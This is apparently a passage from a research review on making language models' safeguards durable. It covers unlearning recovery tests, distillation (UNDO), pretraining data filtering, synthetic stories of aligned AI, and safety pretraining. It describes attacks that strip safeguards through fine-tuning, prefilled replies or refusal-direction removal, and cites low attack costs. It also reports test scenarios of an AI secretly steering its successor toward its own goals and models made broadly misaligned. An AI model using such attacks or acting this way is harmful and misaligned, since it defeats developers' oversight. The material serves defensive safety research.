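Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they estimate it with facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The researchers make the model unlearn all of them, retrain it on four fifths, and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning when one treaty was signed doesn't tell anyone when a different bridge opened. If accuracy on the held-out facts returns, those facts were still in the weights, and retraining only undid a general habit of not producing them. The recovery rate is

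accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining,

both measured on the held-out facts. If the original scores 70 percent and the unlearned model 63 percent, the rate is 90 percent.

The researchers tested RMU and two simpler methods, one that trains the model to give the facts a low probability and one that trains it on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent whenever unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Even when the researchers let RMU severely damage the rest of the model, retraining still recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

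Unlearning worked better on facts that Deeb and Roger invented. They gave made-up people random birth years, taught these to the model by fine-tuning, and then made it unlearn them. With the two simpler methods, the recovery rate was below 35 percent. That is close to complete removal, because a model guessing among four answers is right a quarter of the time, so the rate can't fall to zero. Fine-tuned facts are evidently easier to remove than pretrained ones, perhaps because fine-tuning stores them more superficially. Some developers test unlearning on invented facts like these, so their results will overstate how well the method works.

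The test can prove that knowledge remains but not that it is gone. If a method hid every fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works only for separate facts, and much of what makes a model dangerous is skill, which can't be divided that way. Still, it is a much stricter test of an unlearning method than the usual questions and answers. According to *K-Bench* (2026), methods that change the weights still rest on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are a sufficient sign of what a model knows.

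### Starting again with fresh weights

If the old weights retain what they learned, a developer could keep the unlearned model's behaviour but discard its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* using distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities.

They first showed why good behaviour isn't enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another, called the oracle, on English alone. To make the bilingual model forget Korean, they trained it to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until the two gave almost identical probabilities. No method that trains on outputs could hope to do better. They also trained a student with random initial weights to imitate the oracle. When they then trained all the models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while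 the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

This is some of the clearest evidence for premise 2. The two students had learned from the same teacher and behaved alike before the retraining, but only one had weights that had ever encoded knowledge of Korean. They are a real example of what *Hair-Trigger Alignment* had proved possible.

In practice, developers have no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used models that had unlearned Korean, or multiplication and division, by standard methods such as RMU. Distilling these models into fresh weights made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as for a model never trained on the material. The benefit depended on the teacher's quality. RMU had struck a poor balance between removing multiplication and division and keeping other arithmetic, and its student gained less.

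Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights without discarding them completely. The method, UNDO, sets the student's initial weights to

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, and then distils the unlearned model into this damaged copy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Larger values of α erase more of the past and take longer to repair, so a developer can choose how much protection to pay for. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Perfect filtering would also have meant labelling the entire pretraining corpus, whereas UNDO needed labels for only 0.01 percent of it.

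Those results come from models with about 100 million weights and from skills that are easy to separate. On Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88 percent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insufficient training, since they could distil on only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining used. That is plausible, but the method remains unproven at realistic scale. Sixty percent of the cost of pretraining a leading model would also be an enormous amount to spend on a safety measure. The method may be more practical for developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, because they could add unlearning beforehand at little extra cost.

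### What a defence can hope to achieve

Researchers have mostly tested these defences against fine-tuning, but someone with the weights has easier options. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested three open-weight models against attacks that require no training. These attacks either combined malicious instructions with a supplied opening for the reply or removed the refusal direction. One model had received safety training during pretraining, and another had a safeguard designed to make the model destroy itself under harmful fine-tuning. Harmful replies still increased substantially, which shows that a defence can work against fine-tuning and leave the model open to other attacks.

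Fine-tuning also remains a problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can defeat defences against fine-tuning. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only make the attack more costly. Tamirisa and colleagues had likewise excluded from TAR's scope attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original pretraining cost, since such attackers could train a model without safeguards themselves.

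A repair of any kind can therefore, at most, make the material as hard to restore as it would be to teach to a model that never learned it. Repairs that used fresh weights came close to this limit in small models. RMU and circuit breakers were far below it after 16 steps of fine-tuning. Developers can also approach the limit by leaving the dangerous material out of pretraining, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does.

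## Changing what a model learns in the first place

Developers who repair a model after pretraining are working with what it has already learned. If they changed the pretraining instead, premise 1 might no longer hold, because the model would never have learned the harmful knowledge or patterns of behaviour. Casper and colleagues describe keeping unsafe data away from a model as an intuitive countermeasure. Testing this is expensive because each comparison requires training at least two models from scratch, so most of the models in this research are small.

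### Leaving dangerous text out

*Deep Ignorance* reports on models with 6.9 billion weights that researchers trained on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. They wanted a model that knew ordinary biology but couldn't answer the WMDP biology questions. Their filter has two stages:

1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a program searches all the training text for these terms. About 92 percent of documents contain fewer than two of them and stay in.
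2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the other 8 percent and removes those it judges dangerous.

Because the keyword search needs so little computation, the whole process took only a day and a half on 80 processors. The classifier used less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the main part of pretraining they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42 percent of the total. They saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

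Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions in WMDP, the usual test of dangerous knowledge, while random guessing scores 25 percent. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also built a stricter test, in which the model rates each answer separately so it can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

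These models differ mainly in whether their training data contained the dangerous text, so comparing them can show whether attacks on the prompt depend on stored knowledge. Worked examples and automatically optimized additions to the prompt extracted less knowledge of the dangerous material from the filtered models than from the unfiltered one, and very little on the stricter test. None of the models had been through safety training, so these attacks had no refusals to overcome. The result still supports the view that a jailbreak can only bring out what a model has learned or what the prompt supplies.

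The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers.

### How much an attacker has to spend

The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time.

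That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they are a harmless substitute for dangerous material. Collecting the dangerous material itself might be harder, but nobody has measured how much effort it would take or how good the collection would have to be.

Maiwald and colleagues studied filtering in models that predict hidden parts of protein sequences, as a language model predicts words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the gap widened as the models grew. When predicting the effects of mutations, for example, the filtered models' improvement with size was 36 percent of the unfiltered models' improvement for viral proteins and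 99 percent for other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the removed data restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model.

Even if a filter is perfect, an attacker can still teach the model the missing material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make this harder. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the documents most strongly related to it from the training text, up to 20 percent of all tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model assigned them a lower probability.

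To measure the resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens that took. Token filtering hides individual medical words instead of removing whole documents. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, was applied here after filtered pretraining.

| Model size (weights) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | Filtering and suppression |
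|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the amount of fine-tuning needed by about 20. A developer can therefore make a model harder to teach than one that never saw the removed text. The side effects were modest. General text became slightly harder to predict, and the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone.

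But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. The measure may also understate how long medical knowledge takes to recover, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style. At the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one, but it had lost its advantage over token filtering.

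### When the knowledge comes from somewhere else

A model can use a fact in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on 1,000 questions about biology papers, with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. A chatbot that can search the web could find the facts it lacks and use them in the same way.

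Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made them much worse at using such passages. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passages, every defence failed. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This point is less reassuring for tasks where the hard part is combining many passages or applying them.

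The same weakness could be useful to companies that host their own models. A provider could train a model without teaching it dangerous biology, then connect it to a database on the subject only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

The researchers also had Claude replace the dangerous facts in the biology documents with false ones, then added the rewritten documents to the last phase of training. This slowed later fine-tuning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

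### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering removes knowledge, but developers may also want to change how a model tends to act. Claude Opus 4's remark about "making paperclips" suggests that models learn from stories how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model would behave better if it learned from stories in which AIs behave well.

Researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 percent of documents. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus several billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total. In one model's synthetic documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots, and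 explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from the questions based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table shows the percentage of situations in which each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

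| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. Doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone, and that advantage largely disappeared after post-training.

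A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 45 percent is weak evidence that ordinary pretraining gives a model bad intentions. The model may simply have had no strong preference. The results are better evidence that pretraining can teach a preference for good behaviour.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Part of this difference reflects the post-training's safety examples, which were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic content, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training aimed at those risks might have narrowed the gap.

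The model trained on text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. If so, a base model's dispositions are a poor guide to how the finished model will behave.

Developers may not have to repeat all of pretraining to get the benefit. When Tice and colleagues added the documents throughout, the post-trained model chose badly 13.2 percent of the time in their comparison of training stages. When they added them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of which were synthetic, the rate was 15.2 percent. The average score on seven tests of ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Scores on some tests fell further, including an 11-point drop on a test of physical common sense for the model trained with the documents throughout. Training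 one of these models took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to find out how much these differences were due to chance.

### Whether the better behaviour lasts

According to the theory of elasticity, further training will pull a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Tice and colleagues tested this by training post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models made misaligned choices at roughly the same rates as at the end of post-training, and none returned to its rate from the end of pretraining.

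This is evidence against elasticity in one realistic setting, from a larger test than most of those that support the theory. But the test could detect a return to earlier behaviour only if post-training had changed that behaviour appreciably. The model trained on text about aligned AI already made good choices before post-training, so elasticity would predict little change. For the ordinary model, post-training had lowered the rate only from 45 to 34 percent, even with the favourable prompt. Both models had also seen the multiple-choice questions before, so the further training was milder than training on entirely new material would have been.

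By contrast, all four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The model trained on text about aligned AI was not consistently less misaligned than the others. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it suggested censoring all dissent.

The tests also mostly measure whether a model picks the better of two written options. It may behave differently when it has to think of the options itself, use software tools or keep to a decision over a long task, but models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to be tested on them. Their post-training also left out the long reinforcement learning that leading companies use, so it is uncertain whether the effect would persist in a commercial model.

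### Teaching a model to judge what it reads

Developers can also keep harmful material in the training data and teach the model what is wrong with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful text to explain the harm. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst text became conversations in which someone refuses a request and explains why, and then essays that draw a moral lesson.

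They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this data, then gave them all similar safety training. After this training, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The differences appeared after harmless fine-tuning on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
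| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The 5-point rise after training on only the safest text may be partly chance, but that training clearly didn't help. Adding explanations or refusals to the training helped each time.

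The researchers also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful passages to teach the model to expect the tag near harmful text. While the model is writing, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the tag. The full method lowered attack success to 8.4 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they used tags only in fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining. Learning the association early therefore seems to have made it more durable.

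The method takes a lot of preparation because a model has to write 100 billion tokens of new text. Maini and colleagues found that general ability stayed about the same, but they report a modest effect on over-refusal in one place and none in another. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), varied how far into pretraining this kind of data first appeared. Starting earlier caused no obvious loss of ability and seemed, if anything, to improve it.

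### Harmful answers from harmless text

Rewriting or removing bad text doesn't control what a model infers from the text that remains. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this with a small artificial world of drugs and their effects. The model is allowed to learn that drug B causes heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects, but it should refuse to tell someone which drug would cause heart failure in another person. Answering that question only requires reversing the fact the model was allowed to learn.

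The researchers removed every example of forbidden answers from the training data. After safety training, the model refused direct requests, but harmless fine-tuning then raised attack success to 43.2 percent, even though the model had never read a forbidden answer. Rewriting the examples as warnings did no better, with an attack success rate of 62.0 percent. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent.

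This world is simple, and real weapons knowledge is harder to derive than a reversed sentence. Still, the experiment shows that a filter has to cover any facts from which the dangerous ones can be derived, which can include facts people need for good reasons.

Their alternative is to have the model judge text as it reads. They split the pretraining text into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier added a verdict after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with the kind of harm. They cut the text off after any unsafe verdict. The model learns to write such verdicts about its own replies and to stop when a verdict is unsafe. In the artificial world, this kept the attack success rate at 2.2 percent after fine-tuning, without reducing accuracy.

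The researchers then trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of real text with verdicts. It recognized 91.2 percent of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4 percent for a model that learned to write verdicts only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded 7 percent of the time. The model from *Safety Pretraining* had a rate above 75 percent, or above 60 percent with its special search procedure.

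However, these figures apply only when a company controls the fine-tuning. The company mixes a few safety examples into the customer's data and starts each reply with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these two measures, attack success rose to 20.75 percent after harmless fine-tuning and 79.5 percent after harmful fine-tuning. The method therefore protects a hosted model much better than an open-weight one. It also uses extra compute on every reply, because the model has to write a verdict after each passage.

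### Why missing knowledge is not the same as good values

Filtering worked well for biology but badly for harmful behaviour in general. *Deep Ignorance* tested this further by attacking models from *Safety Pretraining*. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and examples of bad behaviour in the prompt could make them behave badly too.

Their explanation is that knowledge and dispositions come from different amounts of text. A scientific fact is precise, and a model can learn it only from the few documents that contain it or from facts that imply it. Without those sources, the model can't produce the fact, even if it wouldn't refuse to. Dispositions such as rudeness or a readiness to help with a crime don't require that precision. A model can pick them up from many ordinary texts, or from an instruction in the prompt, so there is no small set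 of documents to remove.

Suppose a model has never read anything about poisons. It can't tell a murderer which one to use, but its training has given it no reason to refuse. If the murderer pastes in a page from a toxicology handbook and asks for help with the dose, the model may well help. Another model knows what the handbook says and refuses out of concern for the victim, but someone who fine-tunes away that concern can get the same information from the model.

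The explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies differed in model size, filters and measures of success. The division is also incomplete, since Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI lowered their models' misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent. A better test would filter the same corpus twice, once to remove a body of facts and once to remove text about a kind of conduct, with the same amount of text removed each time. It would then compare how quickly fine-tuning restored each.

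An attacker with an open-weight model can reverse its good values with a few examples, because the model already understands the alternative. Restoring missing knowledge is harder, because the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model. Good values are more useful when nobody is attacking, since a model will face many situations where it could do harm with knowledge that no one thought to filter out.

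### Learning concepts as people do

A more speculative proposal is to have a model organize what it learns by grouping things as people do. The model might then learn from a few examples what people care about, and apply this correctly to new cases.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measure this by asking which of two things a third is more like. A person might say that a wolf is more like a dog than like a sofa. The rate at which a model gives the same answers as people is its representational alignment. They treat teaching as sending such answers over a noisy line, on which a share ε of the answers arrives reversed because teacher and student see the world differently. To place a new object among n known ones in d dimensions, the student needs a number of answers that grows with

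d log n / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)].

If ε is 0.1, the denominator is 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. At 0.4 it needs about 34 times as many, and at 0.5 the answers are useless. At 0.9 it needs the same number as at 0.1, because a student that is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts that models with high or low alignment will learn from few examples better than those in the middle.

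A comparison of 491 image models with over 425,000 human judgements confirmed this pattern. The most human-like models were also the best at identifying unaltered photographs that fool most classifiers. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models identified 59.9 percent of these correctly, the five closest to average alignment 10.3 percent, and the five least human-like 30.9 percent. Much of this difference may arise because some models are more accurate overall. After the researchers corrected for ordinary accuracy, the correlations between robustness and distance from average alignment were at most 0.24.

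Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) applied the idea to morality in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They collected human ratings of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. A simple learning program chose among 25 of them, received the human rating as a reward, and used a language model's judgements of similarity to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. Programs that used more human-like judgements earned higher rewards and chose fewer immoral actions while learning, and they did better on the other 25 actions, which they had never tried. The pattern held for nine of ten human values, but not clearly for ratings of how difficult an action is.

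The program's predictions for new actions are

**ŷ** = K\*ᵀK⁻¹**y**,

where **y** contains the ratings it has seen, K the similarities among the actions it has tried, and K\* their similarities to the new ones. Suppose it has tried only stealing candy, which people rated −2. If it judges stealing a bicycle to be 0.8 similar, it predicts −1.6 and avoids the theft. With a similarity of 0.1 it predicts −0.2 and might go ahead.

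The same formula shows that a program can have human-like concepts without having human values. If a thief trains the program and rates stealing candy at +2, the program predicts +1.6 for the bicycle. Reversing all the ratings reverses all the predictions, so the program learns bad values as quickly as good ones. Better concepts might therefore help both developers and attackers change a model's values with fewer examples.

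Collecting human judgements also takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of actions. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, and 1,000 make almost half a million. Wynn and colleagues collected their judgements from English-speaking internet users in the United States, whose moral views not everyone shares. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that a model may copy people's biases along with their concepts, and that human concepts are a poor guide to subjects such as protein folding.

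Human-like concepts also seem to give little protection against deliberate attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked 118 image models with tiny changes to photographs and compared the models' robustness with their scores on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to human or animal vision. Average similarity to recordings from primate brains explained at most 13 percent of the differences in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1 percent under the weakest attack and had no significant relation to robustness under stronger ones. A few individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, particularly those that measure how models respond to texture and shape.

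Hoak and colleagues left out seven models built to imitate an early stage of biological vision because the attack software couldn't run on them properly. They suspect that this problem had made such models look more secure in earlier research. None of the three studies trained a language model to have human-like concepts and then tried to fine-tune its safeguards away, so there is no direct evidence that such concepts would make its values harder to remove.
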